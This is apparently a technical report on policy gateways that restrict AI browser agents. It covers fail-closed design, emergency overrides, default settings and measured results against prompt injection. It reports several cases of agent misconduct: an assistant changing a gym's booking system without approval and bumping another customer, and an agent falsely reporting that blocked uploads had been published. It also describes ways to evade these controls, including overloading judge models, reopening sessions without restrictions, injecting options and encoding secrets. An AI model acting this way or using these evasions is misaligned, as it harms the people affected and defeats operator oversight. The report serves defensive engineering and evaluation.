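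Release 0.42.0, of 9 November 2026, made the security settings persist through such restarts. According to agent-browser's documentation, the program keeps the domain allowlist, the action policy and the categories that need confirmation in a file that only its owner can read. It reapplies them after a crash, a forced stop or an idle shutdown. If the file is corrupt, or if other users on a Unix machine can access it, the program does not start and prints the file's name.

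Successfully closing a session always deletes its settings file, so the user can clear a damaged file this way. The file stays in place if the policy denies the close command or the command is still waiting for confirmation. An operator who wants the restrictions to last should therefore keep the agent from closing its own session. Otherwise the agent could close it and open a new one without the restrictions, unless the new session gets the same restrictions from a settings file or an environment variable.

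Some rules depend on what the agent has already done, so after a restart the gateway needs the session's history as well as the rules. Without that history, it can't enforce a rule that the agent may order only one keyboard, or a ban on a harmful combination of actions. Muruaga acknowledges that an attack split across two sessions gets through for the same reason. The gateway should rebuild the history from its log, including which permits the agent has used, before it accepts new actions.

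A restart may also interrupt an action while the agent is waiting for its result. Before release 0.39.1 (13 October 2026), agent-browser could run a command twice, because its command-line program resent the command when the background process's reply got lost. The program no longer resends a command that changes something once it has sent any part of the request. It reports `outcome_unknown` instead, so that the caller can check what happened. It still retries commands that only read data.

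### How often a closed gateway refuses

Failing closed makes the agent depend on every service behind the check. Suppose the gateway needs a policy engine, an approval service and a log store, and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that all three work for a given action is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.9970

so the gateway refuses about 0.3 per cent of actions for reasons unrelated to the policy. For a task of 40 actions, the chance of meeting no such refusal is

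0.9970⁴⁰ ≈ 0.887

and about 11 per cent of tasks meet at least one.

Real outages cluster, so the same total downtime affects far fewer tasks. Over a 30-day month, 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime. Suppose each of the three services has all its downtime in one block, the blocks don't overlap, and a task takes ten minutes. A task then meets an outage if it starts during one or in the ten minutes before it. Those periods total 3 × (43 + 10) = 159 minutes in a month of 43,200, so about 0.4 per cent of tasks are affected. But all the company's agents stop at once during an outage, and a task that starts early in one can't finish by trying again a second later.

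Retrying helps with brief, independent faults, but not with a 43-minute outage, in which the second try fails as well. The gateway can safely repeat a policy check, since a check changes nothing outside the agent. If it repeats each failed check once, the share of 40-action tasks that have at least one action refused falls from 11 per cent to about 0.04 per cent under the first set of assumptions.

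### The case for failing open

Some tasks can't wait 43 minutes, and blocking an action can do harm. The gateway may stop the agent from cancelling an order after it has bought two keyboards by mistake, or from booking a hotel after it has booked the flight. Users who lose their work because the log server is broken will also look for a way around the gateway, and may keep using it after the server is repaired.

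Failing open is an easy choice for a check that only advises. agent-browser compares the browser's version with Google's announcements of security fixes and warns the user if the browser is out of date. The check never blocks a command. If it can't reach the announcements within a few seconds, it shows nothing, so a user who sees no warning can't tell whether the browser is current or the check failed.

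Failing open is much riskier for a gateway than the 0.3 per cent suggests. At 100,000 actions a day, it would release about 300 unchecked actions on average. Most would be scrolls and page loads, and few would coincide with an attack if faults were random. But Muruaga assumes an attacker who can observe which actions succeed and use that to find the limits of a policy. Such an attacker could wait for an outage, or try to cause one, and then get harmful actions through unchecked. For example, a page with an enormous amount of text might slow a judge model until it exceeds its time limit, and a flood of trivial actions might fill the log's disk.

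The argument for failing open is therefore strongest for actions that change nothing, and for checks that an attacker can't overload. It is weak for payments, messages to strangers and changes to an account's access rights.

### Keeping some actions running

During a fault, the gateway could let the agent read while it blocks everything else. In agent-browser, the policy for such a period could be:

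```json
{"default": "deny", "allow": ["snapshot", "get", "scroll"]}
```

The agent can look at the page it already has open, but it can't click, type or go to another address. The "read" and "wait" categories sound harmless but are excluded on purpose. The "read" command can fetch a web address, and an address can carry private data to another site. The "wait" category includes waiting for a JavaScript condition, as the agent-browser README shows. The agent supplies the code for that condition, and the code can also do other things in the page.

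A finer division needs a measure of how much harm each action could do. Muruaga computes one from three values between 0 and 1:

I = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × sensitivity of the data

The operator chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and "reach" is Muruaga's "blast radius", the extent of the damage an action could cause. Muruaga uses the score to decide which actions need a person's approval, but a gateway could also use it to decide which actions may continue during an outage. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an order rated 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.53, and reading the order history, rated 0, 0.1 and 0.4, scores 0.11. If the limit is 0.3, the agent can still check whether its last order went through, but a new order must wait. The operator sets the ratings in advance, so the gateway can compute the score without contacting another service, but a bad rating would go unnoticed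 until the outage.

If the policy file is broken, the gateway can keep using the last version that worked. The reload function in agent-browser 0.19.0 reads and parses the new file before it replaces the rules in memory, so the old rules stay in force if either step fails. This protects the user from a half-saved edit. But if the failed edit removed the permission to upload, the operator may believe the change took effect while the agent continues to upload files. The program therefore has to report the failed reload prominently, and the policy version in each decision record lets the operator confirm which rules applied.

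### Emergency override

Sometimes a person has to act before the repair is finished, for instance to cancel the second keyboard before the shop sends it. An emergency override lets a named person skip one failed check for one purpose. It needs a record of its own, because the ordinary decision record would show only an action with no verdict:

```json
{"type": "override", "id": "o-7",
 "time": "2026-10-07T15:10:00Z",
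 "person": "operator-3",
 "failed_check": "policy engine",
 "scope": "cancel order K-2399 at https://shop.example",
 "reason": "duplicate order, ships at 16:00",
 "expires": "2026-10-07T15:20:00Z"}
```

The override's scope and expiry time prevent permission for a single cancellation from leaving the agent unchecked for hours. If the log store has failed, the gateway can write the override to a local file and copy it into the main log later. If no storage works, the person can cancel the order in their own browser, and the shop's records will at least show the cancellation.

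The agent must have no way to invoke the override. This is hard to guarantee, as a fault in agent-browser showed. Its command-line program accepts options anywhere in a command, so when an agent used it through MCP, an argument such as the name of a page element could include a domain allowlist that replaced the operator's. Release 0.41.0, of 28 October 2026, rejects such calls. An override that arrives through a separate program, with a credential the agent doesn't hold, avoids the problem.

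### Testing the faults before release

An operator can cause most of these faults deliberately, using a test shop that records every order it receives:

1. Rename the policy file, cut it in half, and replace it with an empty one.
2. Misspell an action's name and the default verdict.
3. Stop the policy engine, then restart it with a delay longer than the gateway's time limit.
4. Fill the disk that holds the log.
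5. Leave an approval request unanswered.
6. Kill the gateway after the decision record and before the click, and restart it.

In each test, the agent tries to place an order that the policy forbids, and the operator checks the test shop's records to see whether the order went through. The operator can't rely on the gateway's own report, because a gateway that has lost its policy may still report that it is working normally. The agent should also try a permitted order once the fault is over, since a gateway that never recovers would pass the first part of every test.

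Ordinary tests can miss such faults, as the source file of agent-browser 0.19.0 shows. None of its ten tests of the policy code loads a policy from a file, so they couldn't detect that the loader discarded errors. One test confirms that an empty allow list permits everything when the policy has no default, and another confirms that a default of "deny" works with a one-entry list, but no test combines an empty list with a default of "deny".

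There are few enough combinations to test them all. For any one action, each of the deny, confirmation and allow lists can be absent, be empty, have entries but no match, or have a match. The default can be absent, "allow", "deny" or misspelt. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 policies, which a computer can check in well under a second once someone has written down the correct verdicts. The operator should repeat the fault tests after every upgrade, even a minor one, because agent-browser changed its response to a broken policy file between versions 0.39.1 and 0.39.2.

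## What products switch on by default

A gateway's design determines which rules it can enforce, and its default configuration determines which of those rules apply if the user changes nothing. The rules that apply on a particular machine also depend on whether its owner has edited the settings and whether those edits took effect.

These can be very different, as agent-browser shows. The program can keep an agent to listed domains, deny whole categories of action and hold others for approval. But according to its documentation, by default it "imposes no restrictions on navigation, actions, or output". With these settings, the agent could place the keyboard order, upload any file and open any site without a check. For production use, agent-browser recommends this configuration:

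```json
{
  "contentBoundaries": true,
  "maxOutput": 50000,
  "allowedDomains": ["your-app.com", "*.your-app.com"],
  "actionPolicy": "./policy.json"
}
```

The first setting puts markers around text from web pages so the model can tell it apart from the program's own output. The second shortens very long pages. Only the allowlist and the policy file can stop an action, and the user has to write both. The configuration doesn't include an approval step for any action.

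Even this configuration can leave an installation unprotected if the user saves it in the project's settings file, because agent-browser ignores policy settings there. Only `maxOutput` of the four settings takes effect in that file, so the program would shorten long pages but not enforce any policy.

### Defaults in eight products

The table below compares the defaults that makers documented in 2026. It draws on the agent-browser and Google Cloud documentation, Browser Use's *All Parameters*, Playwright's *Configuration*, OpenClaw's *Browser control risks*, and AWS's *Nova Act SDK security* and *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. The Chrome row comes from a post by a Google product director, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*. "Not stated" means that the default is unclear from these sources. All entries are makers' descriptions, not test results.

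| Product, and date of its documentation in 2026 | Default verdict | Site limits | File access | Approval | Logging | Enforcement or dry run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-browser, 25 November | Allow | None | Uploads and downloads allowed | None | Not stated | No policy to enforce |
| browser-use, 20 July | Not stated | Optional, with no default list given | Downloads accepted; uploads not stated | Not stated | Optional video and network recordings | Not stated |
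| Playwright's MCP server, 22 November | Not stated | None | Workspace folders only | Not stated | Optional saving of sessions | File limits enforced |
| Amazon Nova Act, 4 June | Not stated | None, unless the developer adds a check | Local files and uploads blocked | Not stated | Not stated | File limits enforced |
| OpenClaw's browser control, 9 September | Not stated | Private network addresses blocked | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Address limits enforced |
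| Chrome's auto browse, 4 August | Allow, unless the critic vetoes the action | Sites relevant to the task | Not stated | Required for high-stakes actions | Work log, and agent's pages tagged in the history | Enforced |
| Google's semantic governance policies, 25 November | Allow, if the call fits the user's request and breaks no rule | Only through rules about tools | Only through rules about tools | None; the verdict is allow or deny | Verdict and reason | Enforced once connected; dry run optional |
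| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's policy feature, 21 August | Deny | Only through rules about tools | Only through rules about tools | Not stated | All evaluations | Enforced once connected; dry run optional |

Most browser tools that block anything by default block actions that few browsing tasks need. Nova Act can't open or upload local files until the developer lists the paths it may use. OpenClaw blocks private addresses, such as a router's settings page or a company's internal server, which an attacker's web page might otherwise reach through the agent. These defaults don't block the keyboard order, because it takes only a click on a public website.

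The default browser profile matters more for the order, but it doesn't fit any column in the table. browser-use starts the agent with a temporary profile that has none of the user's logins. OpenClaw likewise has a dedicated profile for the agent and advises against using a personal one. The agent can't spend from an account it isn't signed in to. This protection ends if the user signs in to the shop in the agent's profile, or if a developer sets browser-use to load the user's own Chrome profile, which takes one line of code.

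Chrome is the only browser product in the table whose documentation describes a default stop before a purchase. Berschadski writes that auto browse pauses for approval before it finalises a contract, submits a financial transaction or sends a mass email, but doesn't specify what administrators can change. Some other protections described in the post, such as rules against sending sensitive company data to public language models, are part of Chrome Enterprise Premium, so ordinary users can't count on them.

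The two cloud products have strict defaults, but only for traffic that passes through them. AgentCore's policy engine denies every call that no policy permits, but it intercepts requests only after an administrator associates it with a gateway. Google's engine must also be connected to a gateway, and it can govern only agents deployed with a particular identity type and gateway setting. Developers can't add these to an existing agent, so a company's older agents could bypass the engine until developers redeploy them with both.

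Some of the limits that are on by default are also weaker than they look. Playwright calls its origin lists and file restrictions "convenience defenses" because they don't affect redirects and an attacker can work around them. An older page, Playwright's *Networking and Security*, told users never to browse untrusted web content with the tool. OpenClaw warns that redirects, the first request from a pop-up window and some background traffic can get past its address check. Nova Act's optional check on web addresses runs after the agent has observed a page. It can stop the agent from continuing there, but the site has already received the request, including any private data in the address.

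### Why makers ship permissive settings

A maker can't write a useful allowlist without knowing which sites the user will visit. Even a list for one site has to include the other domains its pages load from. The example for a single application in agent-browser's documentation includes three outside domains that supply scripts and fonts. Rules about actions have the same difficulty, because a click is usually harmless on a news site but may spend money at a checkout.

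If agent-browser shipped with an empty allowlist and a default of "deny", every new user's first command would fail. Some users would think the program was broken and try a competitor. This is a plausible commercial reason for permissive settings, but the makers' documentation gives no figures on how many users would leave.

Stricter settings can also break installations that already work. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP server that a malicious website could reach through DNS rebinding, a trick that points the site's domain name to the user's own machine. Version 0.25.0 added an option to list the permitted hosts, but to avoid breaking existing setups, the default still permits every host and the server only prints a warning at start-up. OpenClaw has a similar exception for older programs that connect to its browser extension, but it describes this as lasting for "one migration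 window" and asks users to switch it off once they have updated those programs.

Makers can tighten a default later if they let users opt out. Version 0.0.55 of Playwright's server began blocking local addresses and files outside the workspace, but it also added an option that restores unrestricted access (NewReleases, *github microsoft/playwright-mcp v0.0.55*). A developer whose agent stopped working could therefore fix it with one setting.

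### The case for stricter defaults

A user who installs agent-browser and asks it to summarise a page will get the summary, but no sign that the agent could also have uploaded a file. With a strict default, the user learns that a permission is missing as soon as the agent needs it. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, applied to a product instead of a rule. It is strongest for people who will never read the documentation, because they will keep the shipped configuration. A developer who can write a policy file needs a safe default less.

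Defaults matter less if users often change them, but the makers' documentation has no figures on how often they do. The available evidence is indirect. The incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show that some users switch to automatic approval when prompts interrupt them too often, but they don't show what share of users do this.

A strict default is therefore more likely to stay on if it rarely interferes with the task. Blocking local files doesn't affect the keyboard agent until it has to upload the invoice, and the user can then permit access to one folder. Asking before a purchase adds one question per order.

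The right default also depends on the customer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the Claude in Chrome browser extension is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law that protects health information. After an owner turns it on, it still can't open any site until the owner permits specific sites or changes the general rule. This is workable for a hospital, which has administrators to maintain the list, but a person shopping at home would have to maintain it alone.

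### Government guidance on agent permissions

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). The version on the Australian Signals Directorate's website recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Running agent-browser without restrictions in a profile with the user's bank and email logins would go against this advice.

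The guidance warns that a permission can be wrong even if someone once checked it. If a system checks permissions only when it starts, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision later. An incomplete or outdated allowlist can also give an agent more access than its owner intended. In one scenario, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and exploits it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

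The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave further advice on 24 July in a notice about using agents for cyber defence. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, granting the minimum permissions for each approved task, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists the other recommendations, including comprehensive logging and increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence in it grows.

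In August, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, according to a news report cited by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The agency advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve their actions, particularly where other people may be affected. An allowlist wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the assistant had a legitimate reason to use the gym's site. A request for approval might have prevented it, if the request had stated that another customer would lose their place. The gym's server should also have refused the changes, whoever requested them.

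The American standards agency NIST is still gathering views on how to identify agents and control their access. In a draft of 5 February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST asked companies to comment by 2 April on how agents differ from other software and which standards need to change.

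### From dry run to enforcement

Turning on a strict policy all at once can block an agent's legitimate work. In dry-run mode, the gateway computes and logs its verdicts but lets every action through, so an administrator can find mistaken verdicts before enforcing the policy. Google recommends this mode for its semantic governance policies, and Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* tells administrators to produce a "would have been blocked" report before they switch to enforcement.

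A company could introduce its policy in five stages. The limits below are suggestions and should be stricter for agents that can do more harm.

| Stage | What to measure | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run on test accounts | Share of the agent's actions that have a verdict | Every action has one |
| Dry run on ordinary tasks | Tasks in which the policy would have denied a legitimate action | None in 300 tasks |
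| Dry run with planted forbidden actions | Forbidden actions that the policy would have allowed | None |
| Enforcement for one agent | Tasks that a wrong denial stops | No more than the dry run predicted |
| Enforcement for all agents | Result of a regular test with a forbidden action | Never; the test continues |

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If the policy wrongly denied something in one task out of every hundred, the chance of 300 tasks without a wrong denial would be

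0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. A clean run of 300 tasks is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, provided that the tasks are independent and resemble those the agent will do later. Three hundred orders from one shop would prove little about other shops.

For the second stage, AgentCore counts how often a policy in dry-run mode would have changed the decision on a request. AWS treats a sustained zero as the main sign that a policy is ready, because enforcing it won't block current traffic. But a zero doesn't show that the policy works, since a rule against uploads that names the wrong tool would also score zero because it never applies to anything. AgentCore also counts how often each policy matches a request, which helps reveal such mistakes, and it reports incomplete evaluations.

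The count can also change when another policy takes effect, because AgentCore compares each policy under test only with the active ones. Suppose a company is testing one rule that permits orders at a shop and another that forbids orders over $50. No active policy permits orders yet, so AgentCore already denies a $60 order by default, and the second rule's count is zero because it would change nothing. Once the company activates the first rule, the $60 order would go through unless the second rule stopped it. An administrator should therefore check the counts again after every change. In this case the company should activate the second rule first, or the agent could place orders over $50 in the meantime.

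When a policy depends on a score, such as a classifier's confidence that a message is violent, the administrator has to choose the score at which the policy denies a request. AWS suggests collecting scores for days or weeks and comparing them with requests that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. In a hypothetical set with 10 malicious requests, a threshold of 0.65 might catch 9 of them and wrongly deny 4 harmless ones. Raising it to 0.8 might catch only 7 but wrongly deny just 1. Recall, the share of malicious requests caught, would fall from 90 to 70 per cent, while precision, the share of denials that are correct, would rise from about 69 to 88 per cent. A company that handles payments might accept the extra false alarms at 0.65, while one that sorts newsletters might not.

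During a dry run, the policy under test doesn't block any of the agent's actions. AgentCore can test one new policy while still enforcing the others. Google's dry-run setting applies to everything that one connection sends to the policy engine, so a company that already relies on these policies should test new ones on a separate gateway. A dry run also can't show how an agent would react to a refusal. The agent might give up or try many other ways to do the same thing, so the fourth stage starts with a single agent.

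The documentation for agent-browser describes no dry-run mode, but a developer could imitate one for its action categories. The program that runs the agent would require confirmation for every category, log each confirmation request with the verdict the draft policy would give, and then confirm the action automatically. This wouldn't work for the domain allowlist, which blocks requests without a confirmation step.

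### Testing that the gate is live

A gateway's settings can give the wrong impression of what it enforces. In a sample response in AWS's documentation, one policy has the status "ACTIVE" but the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so it runs but can't block anything. An administrator who reads only the status would think the policy was protecting the agent. Even a policy whose enforcement mode is also "ACTIVE" blocks nothing if the whole engine is in dry-run mode.

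A more reliable check is to attempt a harmless action that the policy forbids. For agent-browser, the policy could allow only page loads and simple reading:

```json
{"default": "deny", "allow": ["navigate", "get"]}
```

The operator then runs three commands:

```bash
agent-browser --action-policy ./policy.json open https://example.com
agent-browser get title
agent-browser eval "document.title"
```

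The second and third commands both get the page's title, but the third does so by running a script, which the policy doesn't allow. If the policy is in force, the second command prints the title and the third fails. If both print it, the policy isn't in force. The test needs the permitted command because agent-browser blocks almost everything when its policy file is broken, so a broken file could also make the third command fail. A test of the real policy should use that policy and a harmless action it forbids.

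The operator also has to find the record of the refusal:

| Did the action run? | Is there a record of a denial? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The gate and the log work |
| No | No | The log is broken, or something other than the gate stopped the action |
| Yes | Yes | The gate is in dry-run mode, or the action took another route |
| Yes | No | The gate never received the action, or has no rule against it |

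With agent-browser, the program that runs the agent may have to write this record itself. Optional recordings need the same check. Browser Use warns that if the extra software for video is missing, browser-use saves no video and reports no error.

To test Google's engine, the operator could write a temporary rule that forbids a harmless tool, such as one that tells the time, and then ask the agent for the time. The call matches the user's request, so only the rule can be the reason for a denial. The verdict and the reason should appear in the semantic-governance-policy log. Google Cloud lists several possible causes for a missing verdict. The engine may be inactive, the gateway may not be connected to it, or the address to which the agent sends its model requests may not match the condition for checking them. That mismatch could occur when a company switches model providers, even if nobody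 has changed the policy.

The test has to use the same route as the agent. Typing a command in a terminal proves little about an agent that sends its actions through MCP. The model might also decline to propose the forbidden action, which would leave the gate untested. If a gateway checks tool calls directly, the operator can avoid this by sending a prepared call through the agent's connection, without involving the model.

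A policy change takes a few seconds to reach AgentCore's engine, and a change to Google's intent setting can take a few minutes, so a test straight after a change may check the old configuration. The operator should repeat the test after every upgrade and every edit to the rules, even edits that seem harmless. For example, browser-use stops supporting wildcard patterns in a list once the list has 100 or more domains, so adding the hundredth entry to a blocklist could unblock all the subdomains that an earlier wildcard entry covered.

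## What the checks have been measured to stop, and what they cost

An evaluation of a gateway needs three numbers: how many harmful actions the gateway stops, how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, and how much time the checks add. The first number means little without the second, because a gateway that refuses every action also stops every attack. In an invented test, an agent attempts 20 tasks that contain planted attacks and 100 ordinary tasks:

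| Gateway | Attacks that cause harm | Ordinary tasks completed | Time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 | 90 of 100 | None |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 100 | None |
| Checks each action | 1 of 20 | 88 of 100 | 3 seconds |

Refusing everything gives the best figure for harm and is useless. Checking each action lets one attack through but costs only two ordinary tasks.

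The test also needs a baseline. Without a gateway, 12 of the 20 attacks failed, so the checks prevented 7 of the 8 harmful outcomes, or 88 per cent. The checks would appear to have stopped 19 of 20 attacks, or 95 per cent, if the test had no baseline.

Singh and Srinivasa cite an evaluation of Progent, a system that checks every tool call against fixed rules. On AgentDojo, the benchmark Muruaga also used, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.4 to 76.3 per cent. AgentDojo's agents call named tools, so Progent didn't have to work out what a click would do.

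### Attacks that the rules exclude in advance

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE in a browser on two user tasks from WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents. The tasks were commenting on a GitLab issue and upvoting it. When they reproduced WASP's own attacks, fewer than 17 per cent succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7 per cent against four other models, rates so low that almost any defence would have looked effective.

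CELLMATE blocked all 12 browser scripts written to carry out the attackers' goals directly, such as deleting a project or registering the attacker's login key. Running these scripts is equivalent to using an agent that the attacker fully controls. The policy for the two tasks allowed reading and writing issues.

An agent can't reach any of those 12 goals by reading or writing issues, so the result follows from the policy itself. The test does show that the enforcement works on a real GitLab site. It doesn't cover harm through a permitted action, such as posting a secret in an issue comment. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks because the action in them is posting an ordinary comment, and only the content is harmful. They don't report a completion rate for the legitimate tasks.

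AEGIS inspects tool calls instead of web requests. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 48 attacks based on documented techniques, including malicious database commands, shell commands and file paths. AEGIS looks for 22 patterns associated with such attacks and blocked all 48. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss unfamiliar variants. They don't report how many of the attacks would have succeeded without it.

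On 500 harmless tool calls, AEGIS raised 6 false alarms, or 1.2 per cent. That is a rate per call, and a task may need many calls. If false alarms were independent, the chance of completing 40 calls without one would be

0.988⁴⁰ ≈ 0.617

and 38 per cent of tasks would meet at least one. In fact all six were database queries that contained the word "OR", so an agent that writes reports from a database might meet many and a shopping agent none.

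*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, repeats these figures from the AEGIS paper as evidence that checking actions before they run is practical. The two papers have two authors in common, and the figures in both come from the same experiment.

### Choosing the right policy

A wrong policy fails the user even if it is enforced perfectly. In a test separate from the GitLab attacks, Meng and colleagues measured how well language models choose from a website's ready-made policies. They adapted 209 tasks for shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites from the WebBench set of web tasks. Two researchers labelled each task with the smallest set of policies it needed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly that set in 94.4 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site.

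The keyboard task is harder because the model must also fill in the $50 limit. In 32 of the shopping tasks, the policy needed a value like this. Gemini got both the policy and the value right in 26 of them (81 per cent), GPT-5.1 in 27 and Claude in 31 (97 per cent).

Some errors block legitimate work. For example, one model allowed the agent to create a list on a shopping site but not to rename it, although the user had asked for both. Other errors give the agent permissions it doesn't need. The accuracy figures combine both kinds of error. CELLMATE shows the user the chosen policies and values before the task starts so that the user can correct them.

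CELLMATE also rejects requests that don't name a website. A user who asks for "a keyboard under $50" would have to name a shop before the agent could start. All 209 tasks named their sites, so the accuracy figures don't reflect these rejections.

### Legitimate work that the controls prevent

Singh and Srinivasa measured both harm and completed work. Besides a smaller pilot, they ran a coding agent 300 times on 18 attack tasks and 12 harmless ones, with each task run twice under each of five configurations.

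| Configuration | Attack runs with harm | Attack runs in which the user's task succeeded | Harmless runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 12 of 36 | 29 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 6 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with delivery of approved uploads | 4 of 36 | 24 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Both, with delivery and a check for secret lines | 2 of 36 | 23 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

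As in the pilot, the sandbox prevented all observed harm but stopped every harmless run that needed the network, and delivering approved uploads allowed those runs to work again but also let some attacks through.

The controls also reduced the number of attack runs in which the user's task succeeded, but part of that drop came from how success was measured. Some tasks counted as successful only if a protected file was changed, so they failed when a control correctly blocked the change.

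A stricter content check can also block useful work over a trivial mismatch. In a later experiment, Singh and Srinivasa allowed uploads only if they matched one of four exact messages. The rule blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the approved message had a line break. When they changed the rule to allow either form, it blocked both attacks and allowed both legitimate uploads. They designed this version after finding the problem and tested it in only four runs.

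After each of the four refusals under the exact rule, the agent claimed that it had published the message. An evaluator who relied on the agent's own reports would have wrongly concluded that the rule had no downside.

### A limit in the prompt, the policy or both

Arslan's lending experiment with Janus compared a rule in the model's prompt with a rule in a gate. It used no browser. One model, gemma4:31b, processed 50 loan applications that Arslan wrote: 20 ordinary requests, 12 above the €5,000 limit, 10 with prompt injections and 8 malformed ones.

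The model first extracted details such as the amount from each application, then recommended whether to approve the loan. Arslan ran the rest of the process twice on the same model outputs. The ungated agent paid whenever the model recommended approval. With Janus, a separate program also had to confirm that the amount was within the limit.

| Where the limit appeared | Ordinary loans the model approved | Over-limit loans paid without the gate | Over-limit loans paid with the gate |
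|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and policy | 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy only, currency unit missing | 6 of 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Policy only, currency unit stated | 18 of 20 | 6 | 0 |

With the limit in the prompt, the model declined all the over-limit applications and all ten injections, so the gate had nothing to stop. Arslan then removed the sentence containing the limit, which was also the only sentence specifying that amounts were in euro cents. The model misread many amounts and turned down ordinary loans, so Arslan repeated the test with the unit restored.

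In the repeat, the model approved six loans over the limit, three of which involved no attack. One was €15,000 for solar panels, which the model described as reasonable. The model had no access to the limit. The gate refused all six, and the number of loans it paid matched the number of ordinary loans the model had approved, so the check doesn't appear to have blocked any legitimate work.

The rule guarantees the refusals. As Arslan points out, the ungated agent would also have paid none of the six if it had contained the same three-line check. The experiment is better evidence that a model may propose payments over a limit it hasn't been told about. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because six of 20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12 to 54 per cent, and a single model made each decision once.

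A rule in the prompt may not be enough on its own. In Hossen's browser experiment, most attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 still succeeded when the prompt contained a rule against unauthorised approvals. Such a rule adds almost no overhead and may stop many mistakes, but a gate enforces it even when the model doesn't follow it.

### When the declared amount is wrong

Arslan also tested the gate without the model's judgement, by replacing the recommendation stage with a program that approved everything. It used the amounts the model had extracted in the first two conditions.

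| Source of the extracted amounts | Loans paid without the gate | Loans paid with the gate | Gated payments whose amount the application didn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in prompt and policy | 44 | 24 | 4 |
| Limit in policy only, unit missing | 44 | 23 | 3 |

The gate refused every loan with a declared amount over the limit, 20 in one run and 21 in the other. The unsupported payments got through because the model had extracted the wrong amount. In the first run, the model recorded €4,000 for two applications that Arslan had labelled as requests for €40,000 and €60,000. A planted instruction caused the first error. The second application asked for €4,000 in its main text and €60,000 in a footnote, so Arslan regards the correct amount as arguable. The other two unsupported payments went to malformed applications where the model had guessed the amount.

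The gate applied its rule correctly, since €4,000 is under €5,000. But it checked only the amount the agent declared and did not compare that amount with the application. A gate can check only what someone declares to it or what it can observe, and it allows harmful actions that stay within its rules.

CELLMATE avoids part of this problem by reading the keyboard's total from the shop's page, so a misled agent can't understate it. But the worthless $49 keyboard still passes, and a rule on quality would need a trustworthy source of information about quality.

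### How a count of harm can mislead

A count of zero leaves more uncertainty than it seems to, especially in a small test. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Singh and Srinivasa report upper limits on the rate of harmful runs of about 78 per cent for zero harmful runs out of 2, 19 per cent for zero out of 14 and 8 per cent for zero out of 36. The same formula gives about 6 per cent for the 48 attacks that AEGIS blocked. These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test and assume independent runs, but Singh and Srinivasa ran each task twice.

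Controls can also look more effective than they are when the attack would have failed without them. In one of their tests, the agent never tried to change a protected file even without controls, so the lack of harm with controls in place was not evidence that they worked.

The detector may also miss harm that did occur. In a further test of 72 runs, Singh and Srinivasa searched the uploads for a secret in plain text and in certain encoded forms. They found harm in 2 of the 6 attack runs that used the guard alone, and in 4 of the 6 when they later decoded more of the uploads. A gate's log would be an even weaker measure of harm, because it records what the gate decided rather than what reached the attacker.

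In the test that combined the products SafeAgents and OpenShell, SafeAgents' judge model reached its output limit before giving a verdict in 12 of 80 runs. SafeAgents then blocked the action, as a gate that fails closed should, but Singh and Srinivasa left these runs unscored instead of counting them as good judgements. For SafeAgents alone, they observed harm in 4 of 8 valid attack runs. Another four attack runs were unscored, and if all four had been harmful, the result would have been 8 of 12.

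When the researchers replayed the judge's inputs with a higher output limit, it blocked all 18 actions, including the 12 that had caused errors. This suggests that raising the limit would fix the missing verdicts, but the replay included only suspicious actions, so it doesn't show how often the judge would block legitimate work.

### Attackers who adapt

The experiments with AEGIS, CELLMATE, Janus and the coding agent all used attacks fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts can learn what the gate blocks and try something else. They could reword a command until it matches none of AEGIS's 22 patterns, or encode a secret to get it past the check for secret lines. Encoding already worked in Singh and Srinivasa's tests without any adaptation.

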